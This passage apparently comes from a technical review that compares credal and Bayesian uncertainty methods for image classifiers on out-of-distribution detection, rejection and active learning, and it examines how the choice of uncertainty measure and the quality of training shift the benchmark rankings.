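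Each method uses the uncertainty measure from the paper that introduced it. For example, a deep ensemble detects foreign images by mutual information, and a credal wrapper by the entropy difference. Users get the same setup when they take a method off the shelf, but a gap between two methods' scores can come from the networks, from how their outputs are interpreted, or from the uncertainty formula. A separate experiment varies the formula for methods that produce samples. For rejection, every method ranks images by total uncertainty, or by a substitute if its paper defines none.

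On CIFAR-10, the near OOD score is the AUROC against CIFAR-100, and the far OOD score is the average AUROC against MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365. On ImageNet, the near score averages SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far score averages iNaturalist and Textures. The near datasets aren't always harder to detect than the far ones. On ImageNet, the deep ensemble scores 71.7 against SSB-hard, but its 84.9 against NINCO is higher than its score against either far dataset.

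### The main results

All scores in the table are multiplied by a hundred, and "rejection" is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve.

| Method | ImageNet: rejection | ImageNet: near OOD | ImageNet: far OOD | CIFAR-10: rejection | CIFAR-10: near OOD | CIFAR-10: far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 92.7 | 77.7 | 77.9 | 99.3 | 87.2 | 91.2 |
| Deep ensemble | **93.5** | 78.3 | 82.0 | **99.7** | 90.1 | 92.8 |
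| MC dropout | 92.1 | 77.3 | 78.0 | 99.0 | 83.8 | 89.4 |
| Variational network | 93.0 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 98.2 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| Laplace approximation | 91.6 | 78.5 | 82.1 | 99.3 | 86.8 | 90.1 |
| Credal wrapper | 93.0 | 80.0 | **82.8** | **99.7** | **91.8** | **95.2** |
| Credal ensembling | 93.1 | 80.0 | 82.5 | **99.7** | **91.8** | 95.1 |
| CreBNN | 93.4 | 80.0 | 82.3 | 98.8 | 87.2 | 89.8 |
| CreNet | 92.1 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 98.8 | 75.3 | 81.2 |
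| CreRL | 92.7 | **80.6** | 82.7 | 99.6 | 91.7 | 95.1 |
| EffCre | 86.0 | 64.4 | 67.8 | 98.8 | 61.6 | 60.0 |

On ImageNet, the AUROC varies between runs by 0.3 points or less for every row except Laplace and CreNet, where it varies by up to 0.6. On CIFAR-10 the far scores are less stable, and even the single network's score varies by 1.4 points.

Four credal methods take the first four places in both OOD columns for ImageNet, even counting the methods omitted from the table. Their scores are modest, though. The best near OOD score, CreRL's 80.6, means that about one in five pairs of a familiar and a foreign image is ranked in the wrong order.

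Subtracting a rejection score from 100 gives the error rate averaged over all rejection levels, so an area of 93.5 means an average error of 6.5%. On ImageNet, the single network has an average error of 7.3%, and using ten networks lowers it by about a ninth. On CIFAR-10, the deep ensemble and the wrapper more than halve the average error, from about 0.7% to 0.3%, although the scores look almost identical.

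The single network is a strong baseline for rejection. Only six of the 23 methods beat it on ImageNet, and fifteen do worse. The six include both sample-based and set-based methods, and Hofman and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two matters less for this task than how well one builds the underlying ensemble.

### Ten networks, two readings

The credal wrapper reuses the deep ensemble's trained networks, so training cannot explain any difference between these two rows. The wrapper scores 1.7 points higher than the ensemble against near OOD images on both datasets. Against far OOD images, it scores 0.8 points higher on ImageNet and 2.4 points higher on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues also found an improvement when they introduced the wrapper, but this comparison comes from an independent group.

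Mutual information is not a demanding baseline, however. Temperature scaling is a calibration technique that divides a trained network's class scores by a single number, fitted on held-out data. With one network, it scores 78.8 against near OOD images on ImageNet, compared with 78.3 for the ensemble of ten. The wrapper beats temperature scaling by 1.2 points there and by 2.5 against far OOD images.

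On ImageNet the wrapper scores half a point below the deep ensemble on rejection, and a comparison with credal ensembling suggests that most of this loss comes from how the inputs are ranked for rejection. Credal ensembling classifies with the plain average of its ten members, as the deep ensemble does, and its members follow the same training recipe with the same seeds, so the two methods probably make nearly the same mistakes. But the deep ensemble rejects by the entropy of the average and scores 93.5, while credal ensembling rejects by the highest entropy in the convex hull and scores 93.1. The wrapper classifies with the intersection probability instead of the average, which seems to lower the score only slightly more.

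One would expect this kind of loss from the earlier example with two inputs, where ranking by the highest entropy put an input with one doubtful member ahead of an input with five.

### Dropout, variational networks and Laplace

MC dropout does worse than the unmodified single network in five of the six columns and is 0.1 points better in the sixth. With CIFAR-10 and near OOD images, it scores 3.4 points lower. Beating it is therefore weak evidence for a credal method, because the single network usually beats it too. Hofman and colleagues tried only a 50% dropout rate, which may be too high. In the CreDE experiments, dropout's epistemic scores were much better at 10% than at 40%.

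The variational network matches the credal wrapper on ImageNet rejection, but it scores below the single network in all four OOD columns. On near-OOD images it trails the single network by 2.9 points on ImageNet and 4.4 on CIFAR-10. Its samples resemble one another, as samples around a single solution usually do, so there is little disagreement for mutual information to measure.

The Laplace approximation is the strongest of the three Bayesian methods on ImageNet. It detects near and far OOD images as well as the deep ensemble (78.5 and 82.1 against 78.3 and 82.0), although it starts from one trained network instead of ten. It trails the wrapper by only 1.5 and 0.7 points. On CIFAR-10, however, it scores slightly below the single network in both OOD columns and about five points below the wrapper.

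Laplace is also 1.1 points worse than the single network at rejection on ImageNet. Someone who wanted to reject doubtful images and also detect out-of-distribution ones would have to accept that loss or use the original network's output for rejection, which is possible because the approximation leaves the trained network unchanged.

### Why CreBNN is weak on CIFAR-10 and strong on ImageNet

On CIFAR-10, CreBNN scores 4.6 points lower than the credal wrapper at detecting near OOD images and 5.4 points lower on far ones, and it does no better than the single network. On ImageNet, it ties with the wrapper on near OOD images, is within half a point of it on far ones, and has the second-best rejection score of all the methods.

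The starting weights probably explain most of this. On CIFAR-10, Hofman and colleagues trained the variational networks from random weights, which is hard to do, using ten priors with standard deviations from 0.1 to 3. The ordinary variational baseline has an average error of 1.8% over the rejection curve, compared with 0.7% for the single network. Weak members probably widen the credal sets on familiar images, as they did in the version rebuilt by Löhr and colleagues.

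On ImageNet, the variational baseline and CreBNN both start with each weight's Gaussian centred on the pretrained value, with a standard deviation of only 0.001. CreBNN's ten members therefore begin as copies of the pretrained network with a little noise on the weights. After fine-tuning, they are probably similar to the members of an ordinary fine-tuned ensemble, and their convex hull behaves much like credal ensembling. Consistent with this, CreBNN and credal ensembling both score 80.0 on near OOD images, and they score 82.3 and 82.5 on far ones.

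The ImageNet result is good evidence for treating several competent networks as a credal set. It is much weaker evidence for varying the prior, the original idea of credal Bayesian deep learning, because the benchmark has no control in which ten variational networks share one prior. The description of the priors is also ambiguous, since it gives them a mean of zero but refers to a set-up that centres the ImageNet prior on the pretrained weights. If the prior is centred on those weights, it already contains most of what the network learned in pretraining.

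CreBNN also takes a lot of computation, with 200 passes per image at test time, twenty times as many as the deep ensemble or the wrapper. On ImageNet, the extra passes do not lead to better detection.

### CreRL with a thousand classes

CreRL has the best near OOD score on ImageNet, 0.6 points ahead of the wrapper, and otherwise matches the wrapper on detection. It classifies each image with its best single network and uses the other members only to measure uncertainty, which affects its rejection scores. On ImageNet its rejection score is 92.7, the same as the single network's. On CIFAR-10 it scores 99.6 against the single network's 99.3, so there the spread of the members helps identify that network's mistakes.

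The ImageNet detection result is a little surprising. The biased start was meant to cover every possible distribution before training, and ten members can do this for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. On ImageNet they can cover at most ten of the thousand classes, so the initial credal set is far from representing complete ignorance.

The biased start may help in a different way. A pretrained network that gives one class a probability of almost 1 for every image has a very large loss, and the first training steps have to correct the bias. If each member is biased toward a different class, these corrections could push apart networks that otherwise start from identical weights. The benchmark doesn't include a run of CreRL without the bias, which would test this explanation.

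### Two credal methods below the single network

CreNet and EffCre both score worse than the single network in every out-of-distribution detection column. Neither result should count heavily against the original methods.

CreNet scores 75.3 against CIFAR-100 in the benchmark, while the same group's version scored about 91 in both the CreRL and EffCre experiments. That drop is too large to be an ordinary difference between training runs. The row cites a paper on credal-set interval neural networks instead of the 2024 paper on credal deep ensembles, so it may describe a single interval network rather than an ensemble. Its far OOD score on CIFAR-10 also varies by 3.7 points between runs, the most of any row in the table. The results in the 2024 paper are a better guide to CreDE than this row.

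EffCre scored lower in the benchmark because of its threshold setting. Hofman and colleagues used 0.5, but a threshold of 1 worked better in the detection tests in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*. EffCre's benchmark score of 61.6 against CIFAR-100 is consistent with those earlier tests, where its score fell from 72.0 at a threshold of 0.8 to 33.5 at 0.4.

The reason for such a steep fall becomes visible with two classes. EffCre shifts a class score up and down within limits that are the same for every image, and a lower threshold allows larger shifts. Consider one image with a softmax probability of 0.99 for the first class and one with 0.5:

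| Allowed shifts | Image at 0.99: interval | Image at 0.99: entropy difference | Image at 0.5: interval | Image at 0.5: entropy difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to +2 | 0.93 to 0.999 | 0.35 | 0.12 to 0.88 | 0.47 |
| −5 to +5 | 0.40 to 0.9999 | 1.00 | 0.007 to 0.993 | 0.94 |

With small shifts, the doubtful image gets the higher epistemic score. With large shifts, both intervals contain 0.5, so the highest entropy is 1 bit for both images and their scores differ only because of the lowest entropy. The confident image's lowest entropy is nearer to zero, so its score is higher. Familiar images tend to be the confident ones, so large shifts reverse the ranking and tend to give familiar images the higher scores.

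The same effect can badly hurt rejection. EffCre's total uncertainty is the highest entropy in the credal set, and if that entropy is at its maximum for many images, it can't be used to rank them. This would explain why EffCre has the lowest ImageNet rejection score of the 23 methods, 86.0, even though the single network it starts from scores 92.7 on its own.

A threshold of 1 would probably have repaired most of the damage, but EffCre might still not have beaten the single network it starts from. The single network in the benchmark scores 87.2 against CIFAR-100. EffCre scored 86.8 at its best setting in the earlier paper, which did not report a score for the plain softmax output. The two figures come from different training runs and are only roughly comparable, but they give no sign that shifting the outputs of one network improves detection.

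### Choosing which examples to label

Active learning trains a model on a small labelled set, then repeatedly labels the examples the model is most uncertain about and adds them to the set. The benchmark score is the accuracy averaged over all rounds. On CIFAR-10, the models start with 1,000 labelled images and get 1,000 more in each of nine rounds. One of the two other datasets, RandomRBF, is synthetic numerical data in tables, with five classes, and the models start with only 100 labelled rows.

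The simplest competitor is margin sampling, which asks for the examples where a single network's two most probable classes are closest together. Average accuracies in per cent:

| Method | CIFAR-10: epistemic | CIFAR-10: total | RandomRBF: epistemic | RandomRBF: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 84.3 | 84.3 | 78.3 | 85.7 |
| Credal wrapper | 83.7 | 83.5 | 83.7 | 85.8 |
| Credal ensembling | 83.9 | 84.0 | 80.8 | 85.8 |
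| CreRL | 81.3 | 81.1 | 48.0 | 51.0 |
| EffCre | 80.0 | 81.3 | 83.0 | 85.7 |

A single network with margin sampling reaches 81.5 on CIFAR-10 and 89.0 on RandomRBF. With random sampling, it reaches 79.4 and 87.5. Every method in the table does worse on RandomRBF than this random-sampling baseline.

The ensembles do win on CIFAR-10, but Hofman and colleagues attribute this mainly to ten networks being more accurate than one. Even with random sampling, the ensembles match the single network with margin sampling. On a third dataset, which describes handwritten letters by numerical features, the best methods are within a point of margin sampling. Hofman and colleagues write that no method beats margin sampling on the tabular datasets, but their table shows MC dropout ahead on the letters, at 96.3 against 95.9.

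In these tests, total uncertainty is on the whole at least as good as epistemic uncertainty for choosing which examples to label, and on RandomRBF it is much better. Epistemic uncertainty is supposed to be the right guide because it measures what more data could teach the model. Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundary between two classes and that labels from there are useful. The result removes one of the tasks where a better epistemic score should have helped credal methods.

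### How often the sets contain the human labels

The benchmark also tests three credal methods on images that many people have labelled, where one can check whether the credal set contains the actual distribution of labels. All three methods fine-tune ten pretrained ResNet-50 networks.

The coverage is low. On microscope images of collagen fibres in mouse bone, the class intervals contain the human distribution for 2.9% of the images with the wrapper, 3.6% with credal ensembling and 4.5% with CreRL. Perfect coverage is not possible because the human distributions are imprecise, with about 15 judgements per image, but the sets are clearly too narrow. On computer-generated images of circles and ellipses, the wrapper and credal ensembling reach about 30% and CreRL only 8.4%.

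On a small set of MRI scans with two quality grades, CreRL reaches 83.3% coverage and the wrapper 23.3%. But CreRL's intervals there are 0.67 wide on average, out of a possible 1, so they exclude only about a third of the range. A method can therefore lead the OOD table even if its sets seldom contain the right answer, or contain it because they are so large.

### The advice to practitioners

Hofman and colleagues find that no method is best at every task. They recommend the top method in the relevant table for a single task, and a deep ensemble for good results across all tasks. For users limited to one network, they suggest DDU, which measures how densely the training data surround an input.

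The recommendation of deep ensembles is cautious, and a long record in the literature supports it. In this benchmark, the ensemble ranks first on rejection for both datasets and in active learning on CIFAR-10. It does less well at detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) images on ImageNet, where six methods beat it on near-OOD data and five on far-OOD data.

DDU is a riskier choice than the advice suggests. It does well on CIFAR-10, scoring 89.9 against near OOD images and 93.5 against far ones. On ImageNet it scores 68.1 against near OOD images, almost ten points below an ordinary single network. Near OOD images presumably fall in the same dense regions as familiar ones, so a density score barely separates them.

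In the benchmark, the credal wrapper and credal ensembling are nearly as safe a choice across tasks as the deep ensemble. They lose at most half a point on rejection and less than a point in active learning on CIFAR-10, and they gain between 0.5 and 2.4 points on out-of-distribution detection. Because the wrapper needs no networks of its own, users can train one ensemble, classify and reject with its average prediction, and compute the wrapper's class intervals from the same ten predictions to check whether an image is out of distribution.

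## Does the ranking survive a change of uncertainty measure?

Hofman and colleagues score each method in the probly benchmark with the formula from the method's own paper, and the credal papers mostly do the same. Each AUROC in their tables therefore depends on both how the method produces predictions and which formula turns them into one number.

Pairing a method with a particular uncertainty measure is mostly a convention. Gillis and Trappenberg treat methods and measures as largely separate choices, since any method that returns several predictions can be used with any measure computed from samples. One can therefore keep the same networks, change the measure and see which differences remain.

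### Three formulas for the same samples

Hofman and colleagues did this for the methods that produce samples. The subtraction behind mutual information also works with measures other than entropy for the uncertainty of a single distribution, and they tried two, shown here for the averaged prediction p̄:

- zero-one: 1 − max p̄(k), the chance that the most probable class is wrong
- Brier: 1 − Σ p̄(k)², the chance that two random draws from the distribution give different classes

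The epistemic part is again the uncertainty of the average minus the average uncertainty of the members. In the Brier version this equals the variance of each class probability across the members, added up over the classes. In the zero-one version it is the average of

max pᵢ(k) − pᵢ(k̂)

where k̂ is the top class of the averaged prediction. The table shows AUROC × 100 for near OOD images. BatchEnsemble gives its members one shared set of weights and a small rescaling each. DARE trains its members to make their weights as large as possible without losing accuracy on the training data.

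| Method | CIFAR-100: entropy | CIFAR-100: zero-one | CIFAR-100: Brier | NINCO: entropy | NINCO: zero-one | NINCO: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 90.1 | 79.9 | 89.3 | 84.9 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| DARE | 87.9 | 60.0 | 79.5 | – | – | – |
| BatchEnsemble | 87.5 | 73.0 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 55.0 | 78.7 |
| Laplace approximation | 86.8 | 68.9 | 86.4 | 87.0 | 80.9 | 75.8 |
| MC dropout | 83.8 | 60.8 | 81.6 | 84.0 | 75.3 | 75.9 |
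| Variational network | 82.8 | 68.2 | 81.2 | 80.3 | 64.9 | 75.4 |

Each method uses the same networks for all three uncertainty measures. Against CIFAR-100, the deep ensemble ranks first with every measure, but the order below it changes. DARE is second with entropy but last with the zero-one and Brier measures. MC dropout beats the variational network by 1.0 point with entropy but trails it by 7.4 with the zero-one measure. On NINCO, the Laplace approximation leads the deep ensemble by 2.1 points with entropy and trails it by 2.9 with Brier, although the Laplace scores vary by up to 2.7 points between runs.

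The zero-one version fails because its epistemic part is exactly zero whenever all members have the same top class. Five members that give a class 0.99 and five that give it 0.6 count as agreeing completely. Many familiar and foreign images then tie at zero, and a tie counts as half in the AUROC. A foreign image with a score of zero can at best tie with a familiar one, so the AUROC cannot exceed (1 + f) / 2, where f is the share of foreign images on which the members' top classes differ. For MC dropout against SVHN, the zero-one score is 63.3, compared with 89.8 for entropy. Against MNIST digits, where the dropout passes evidently disagree about the top class, it is 93.2, 1.3 points below entropy.

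Hofman and colleagues write that the members agree on the top class for most inputs, both familiar and foreign. This cannot hold for the deep ensemble against CIFAR-100, because by the bound above, its score of 79.9 requires the members to disagree on at least 60% of the foreign images. This disagreement is also why the deep ensemble loses less than most of the other methods.

The Brier version stays close to entropy on CIFAR-10 but falls behind on ImageNet, probably because squaring makes small probabilities count for very little. If two members each put all their probability on a different class, their mutual information is 1 bit and their Brier score is 0.5. If each member instead spreads its probability evenly over ten classes, and the two groups of ten do not overlap, mutual information is still 1 bit but the Brier score drops to 0.05. Such scattered disagreement is probably common with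 ImageNet's thousand classes.

For the deep ensemble, the choice of uncertainty formula hardly affects rejection. Its average error over all rejection levels is 0.30% on CIFAR-10 with each of the three formulas, and between 6.49% and 6.76% on ImageNet. Hofman and colleagues call the measures nearly interchangeable for this task, but two other methods do better on ImageNet when the zero-one version replaces entropy. The Laplace approximation's error falls from 8.43% to 7.77%, and that of a sub-ensemble, whose members share everything except the last layer, falls from 9.80% to 7.52%. Both are still worse than the ordinary single network, at 7.3%, but part of their poor showing in the benchmark came from the formula.

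This experiment covers only methods whose output is a sample, so it includes none of the credal methods. The four credal methods at the top of the ImageNet detection table were scored only by the entropy difference.

### Ways to measure a credal set

The entropy difference has several competitors. The three weather forecasters from the first section serve as an example, with intervals of 0.1 to 0.7 for rain, 0.1 to 0.6 for sun and 0.2 to 0.7 for cloud:

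| Measure | Forecasters | Maximum for three classes |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy difference | 0.43 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Average interval width | 0.53 | 1 |
| Volume, as a share of all distributions | 0.34 | 1 |
| Generalised Hartley measure | 0.83 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Maximum mean imprecision | 0.60 | 1 |

**Interval width** is the simplest measure. With two classes there is only one interval, and its width is a natural score that needs no extra computation. With more classes one must choose how to combine the widths, and an average over a thousand classes is tiny even if two of them have intervals from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues rejected interval width in the credal wrapper paper because it applies only to binary classification.

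**Volume** measures how much of the space of distributions the credal set fills. Sale, Caprio and Hüllermeier (2023), in *Is the Volume of a Credal Set a Good Measure for Epistemic Uncertainty?*, conclude that it is a meaningful measure for two classes, where it equals the width of the probability interval, but less so for more classes. The distributions over ten classes form a nine-dimensional space, and the convex hull of five predictions has at most four dimensions, so its volume is zero for every image. Interval sets avoid this, but a very narrow interval for one class still makes the volume close to zero, however wide the others are.

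**The generalised Hartley measure** looks at every group of classes. For a group A, the lowest probability the interval set allows is

lower(A) = max(Σ L(k) over the classes in A, 1 − Σ U(k) over the classes outside A)

Rain and cloud together are guaranteed a probability of 0.4, since sun cannot exceed 0.6. Rain alone is guaranteed 0.1 and cloud alone 0.2. The remaining 0.1 must go to one of the two, but the set doesn't determine which. The measure multiplies each such unassigned amount by log₂ of the group's size and adds the results. For the forecasters, the pairs contribute 0.2 and the 0.4 left over for all three classes contributes 0.63. The measure takes a lot of computation. The algorithm Wang and colleagues use goes through every subgroup of every group, which takes about 59,000 steps per image for ten classes.

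*Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) introduces **maximum mean imprecision** (MMI), the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any group of classes. With three classes it is the width of the widest interval, here rain's. Computing it directly requires a search over all groups, but Chau and colleagues provide an upper bound whose computing time grows only in proportion to the number of classes. Half the sum of all the widths, for example, is never below the exact value (0.8 for the forecasters). Because MMI reports only the largest gap, it gives complete ignorance a score of 1 whether there are two classes or ten, while the Hartley measure gives 1 and 3.32 bits.

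The entropy difference gives low scores to narrow intervals around 0.5, and it also fails to distinguish some intervals of different widths. With two classes, the intervals from 0.5 to 1 and from 0 to 1 both score exactly 1 bit, although only the second represents total ignorance.

These questions arose before credal methods for deep networks became common. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2021) compared Bayesian and credal readings of ensembles on declining to predict in uncertain cases. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker, 2022) then compared measures for credal sets, and interval width did best in the binary case. Neither study could settle what happens with ten or a thousand classes.

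### Six measures on identical predictions

Wang and colleagues extended this kind of test to deep networks in their 2026 comparison of sets and samples. They trained a deep ensemble of five networks and three ensembles that save compute by fitting four members into one network. They also tested a variational network and MC dropout, with ten passes each. They repeated everything ten times and applied six uncertainty formulas to the same lists of predictions.

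Three of the formulas treat the list as a sample. Besides mutual information there is label-wise variance, which is the same formula as the Brier version above, and a Wasserstein distance. The latter is the smallest total distance that the members' predictions would have to move to meet at one distribution q:

½ · smallest possible Σ |pᵢ(k) − q(k)|, summed over members and classes

With two classes, the meeting point is the median. The other three formulas (the entropy difference, the Hartley measure and MMI) treat the list as an interval credal set.

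The tests add a new dataset, SeaShip, which contains photographs of six types of ship. Its foreign images are pictures of ships from two other collections (SeaShip-O) and damaged copies of its own photographs (SeaShip-C). The table gives AUROC × 100, averaged over the six kinds of network.

| Familiar / foreign data | Mutual information | Variance | Wasserstein | Entropy difference | Hartley | MMI |
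|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 76.6 | 76.9 | 81.7 | 78.0 | **83.0** | 80.4 |
| CIFAR-10 / Fashion-MNIST | 86.4 | 84.7 | 87.3 | 87.4 | **88.0** | 86.3 |
| SeaShip / SeaShip-O | 86.9 | 86.6 | 88.2 | 85.2 | **88.6** | 87.7 |
| SeaShip / SeaShip-C | 82.5 | 83.0 | 85.1 | 79.3 | **85.6** | 84.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST / SVHN | 91.5 | 90.3 | 93.2 | 92.2 | **94.1** | 92.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST / CIFAR-10 | 90.7 | 89.4 | 91.3 | **93.1** | 91.7 | 90.9 |
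| SVHN / Fashion-MNIST | 97.0 | 95.7 | 97.0 | 96.5 | **97.4** | 96.7 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 97.7 | 96.3 | 97.7 | 96.5 | **98.1** | 97.3 |

The usual comparison, mutual information against the entropy difference, is tied here at four wins each. In the credal wrapper paper, the entropy difference won all seventeen comparisons with ordinary ensembles. The wrapper's advantage over mutual information therefore depends on the data and networks, even when the two formulas stay the same.

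If each side uses its best formula, the credal set does slightly better. The Hartley measure beats the Wasserstein distance in every row, by 0.3 to 1.3 points. This comparison treats both sides equally, but it probably overstates how well both perform, since users can only pick the best formula after seeing the test scores. They also cannot compute the Hartley measure for a problem with a thousand classes.

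Whether a deep ensemble scores better when read as a credal set can depend on the uncertainty measure. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data, the ensemble scores 78.2 with mutual information and 79.5 with the entropy difference, which is the credal measure. Replacing these with the Wasserstein distance and the credal Hartley measure raises the scores to 83.3 and 84.5, so the credal reading stays about 1.2 points ahead. On damaged ship photographs, the same change moves the credal reading from 3.2 points behind (85.0 against 88.2) to 0.4 points ahead (90.3 against 89.9).

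Wang and colleagues suggest that the Wasserstein distance and the Hartley measure do well because they capture the spread of the predictions more directly. That cannot be the whole explanation, because variance also measures spread and is often the worst of the six measures. The Wasserstein distance and the Hartley measure also treat outliers in opposite ways. Suppose there are ten members and two classes. In one case, nine members give the first class a probability of 1 and the tenth gives it 0.1. In the other, five give it 1 and five give it 0.6. The Hartley measure is higher in the first case (0.9 against 0.4), and the Wasserstein distance is higher in the second (2.0 against 0.9). Because both measures do well, the results leave open whether a single outlying member is a useful warning or noise.

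The good result for the Hartley measure also conflicts with the wrapper paper, where switching to it cut the gain over mutual information by half or more. Differences in network quality may explain the conflict. With mutual information, the deep ensemble in the 2026 comparison scores 78.2 against SVHN, while the five-member ensembles in the wrapper paper score almost 90. This explanation is a guess, because no study has varied the training while holding the architecture and the six formulas fixed.

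The ranking of the networks changes less than the ranking of the uncertainty measures. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the masked ensemble (one of the variants that need less compute) comes first and MC dropout last under all six measures, while the deep ensemble is second or third. The gap between first and last shrinks from 6.5 points with mutual information to 4.0 with the Hartley measure, because MC dropout and the variational network gain almost 8 points from the switch. These two Bayesian baselines may therefore do poorly elsewhere partly because they are scored by mutual information.

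For rejection, the entropy difference is the worst of the six formulas on all six test sets. On CIFAR-10 it scores 97.64, against 98.23 for the Wasserstein distance. These scores correspond to average error rates of 2.36% and 1.77%, so the entropy difference leaves a third more mistakes. On the Camelyon17 tumour slides, which have two classes, the Hartley measure and MMI both reduce to interval width. Width beats the entropy difference on these slides for all six kinds of network, on both familiar and new scanners, in line with the 2022 result. Numerical errors in the entropy search cannot be the cause, because an exact formula exists for two classes.

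Wang and colleagues also count statistically significant wins, using ten paired runs for each comparison. These counts can exaggerate small differences. On CIFAR-10 rejection, the Wasserstein distance gets a net score of 28 and the Hartley measure 20, although their averages are 98.23 and 98.22.

### The entropy of the averaged prediction

All six formulas measure epistemic uncertainty, so this comparison leaves out the simplest competitor, the entropy of the average prediction. The wrapper and CreDE papers include it, and in both, the credal method's lead over it is much smaller than its lead over mutual information.

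The result is slightly worse for the wrapper under average precision than under AUROC. In the preprint's ResNet-50 experiments, the entropy of the average beats the entropy difference on three of the four CIFAR pairs, by 0.4 to 1.2 points. The wrapper's total-uncertainty score, the highest entropy in the set, beats the entropy of the average on all four, by 0.3 to 1.1 points. On ImageNet-O, the entropy of the average is no better than guessing, while mutual information and the entropy difference are nearly tied at 63.20 and 63.23.

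In later work, Wang and colleagues leave this baseline out of the CreDRO tables, and the probly benchmark uses it only for rejection. The wrapper's detection lead over the ensemble in that benchmark was therefore measured against only one of the ensemble's two usual scores.

### Measure effects beside the gaps between methods

The next table compares the effects of changing the formula with those of changing the method, in AUROC points. The first six rows come from the ten-member ensembles of the probly benchmark, and the last three come from the five-member ensembles of the 2026 comparison.

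| Familiar / foreign data | What changes | Networks | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | Mutual information to zero-one | same | −10.2 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | Mutual information to the wrapper's entropy difference | same | +1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | Credal wrapper to CreRL | different | −0.1 |
| ImageNet / near OOD | Mutual information to Brier | same | −3.7 |
| ImageNet / near OOD | Mutual information to the wrapper's entropy difference | same | +1.7 |
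| ImageNet / near OOD | Credal wrapper to CreRL | different | +0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | Mutual information to Wasserstein | same | +5.1 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | Mutual information to entropy difference | same | +1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | Entropy difference to Hartley | same | +5.0 |

The zero-one row is an extreme case, since nobody would choose that formula for detection after seeing how it fails. In the other rows, switching from one sensible formula to another can still shift the score by 4 or 5 points, several times the gap between the wrapper and CreRL.

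Comparisons between two credal methods usually use the same measure, the entropy difference, for both. This is true of CreDRO's lead of 0.7 to 2.1 points over the older credal methods, so a mismatch in measures can't explain it. Switching all the methods to another measure could still change their ranking, because they differ in how wide their intervals are and how confident their members are. On CIFAR-10, the Hartley measure takes little enough compute to check this using the existing ensembles' predictions.

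## Small margins, weak baselines and where the gain comes from

On CIFAR-10, one credal ensemble method often beats another by a point of AUROC or less, and changing only the uncertainty formula can move a score by more than that. Such a margin is informative only if it persists when another group trains the networks and if the comparison was fair to the losing methods.

### The same methods in four papers

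Four papers tested overlapping sets of credal methods on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The CreDRO columns below come from Wang and colleagues, and the EffCre column comes from *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*. The October 2026 column comes from *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, by the Munich group behind CreRL and EffCre, and the last column comes from the probly benchmark by Hofman and colleagues. Each cell gives AUROC × 100 against CIFAR-100 and then SVHN, except in the probly column, which has only the CIFAR-100 score because the probly summary averages SVHN with three other datasets.

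| Method | CreDRO paper, 20 networks | CreDRO paper, 10 networks | EffCre paper, 10 networks | October 2026, 10 networks | probly, 10 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 90.6 / 94.8 | 90.1 / 93.3 | – | – | 90.1 |
| Credal wrapper | 91.6 / 95.7 | 91.1 / 94.6 | 91.2 / 95.3 | 91.8 / 97.1 | 91.8 |
| Credal ensembling | 91.4 / 95.5 | 90.9 / 94.9 | 90.9 / 94.9 | 91.7 / 97.0 | 91.8 |
| CreDRO | 92.5 / 97.4 | 92.1 / 97.0 | – | 91.8 / 97.2 | – |
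| CreRL | 91.6 / 94.8 | 91.2 / 93.6 | 89.6 / 92.1 | 91.3 / 96.9 | 91.7 |
| CreDE | 91.2 / 94.3 | 90.7 / 93.8 | 90.8 / 94.4 | – | – |
| Rebuilt CBDL | 88.0 / 90.7 | – | 85.9 / 88.0 | 86.7 / 89.2 | 87.2 |
| EffCre (one network) | – | – | 86.8 / 89.4 | 85.9 / 91.1 | 61.6 |

CreRL's threshold is 1 in the CreDRO and probly columns and 0.95 elsewhere. EffCre's thresholds are 1, 0.95 and 0.5 from left to right.

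In its own paper, CreDRO leads the credal wrapper against CIFAR-100 by 0.9 points with twenty networks and by 1.0 with ten. In the Munich group's October re-run, both methods scored 91.8. The group rebuilt CreDRO from Wang and colleagues' published code, took the other methods from the probly library and trained everything on the same schedule.

The lead disappeared mainly because the wrapper improved. CreDRO went from 92.1 to 91.8 against CIFAR-100 and from 97.0 to 97.2 against SVHN, so the Munich version works about as well as the original. The wrapper gained 0.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.5 on SVHN. This fits the earlier suspicion that the CreDRO paper compared networks of unequal quality, since the wrapper's members there were about a point less accurate. Both papers report the same basic training settings (200 epochs, a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 128), so the difference probably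 comes from a smaller detail, such as image preprocessing or the choice of final checkpoint.

The re-run also covers Tiny-ImageNet, Places365, MNIST and Textures. CreDRO's largest lead over the wrapper is 0.4 points, on MNIST, where scores vary between runs by 0.2 to 0.3. Three runs are too few to show that two methods are equal. Given the spread between runs, a true difference of about 0.25 points on CIFAR-100 or 0.7 on SVHN could have gone undetected, but leads of 1.0 and 2.4 could not.

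Largely the same people produced the October and probly columns, using the same library, so the columns' agreement on the wrapper's 91.8 is weaker confirmation than it looks.

The group repeated the re-run with average interval width as the score. CreDRO and the wrapper tied again on CIFAR-100, at 91.1. On SVHN, CreDRO led by 0.5 points, with a spread of 0.4 for each method. Against CIFAR-100, the deep ensemble scores 90.1 with mutual information in the probly benchmark, and the wrapper scores 91.1 with interval width and 91.8 with the entropy difference. On these figures, a little over half of the wrapper's 1.7-point gain over the ensemble comes from how far the members' predictions spread, and the rest comes from the entropy formula.

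### What a spread over three runs leaves out

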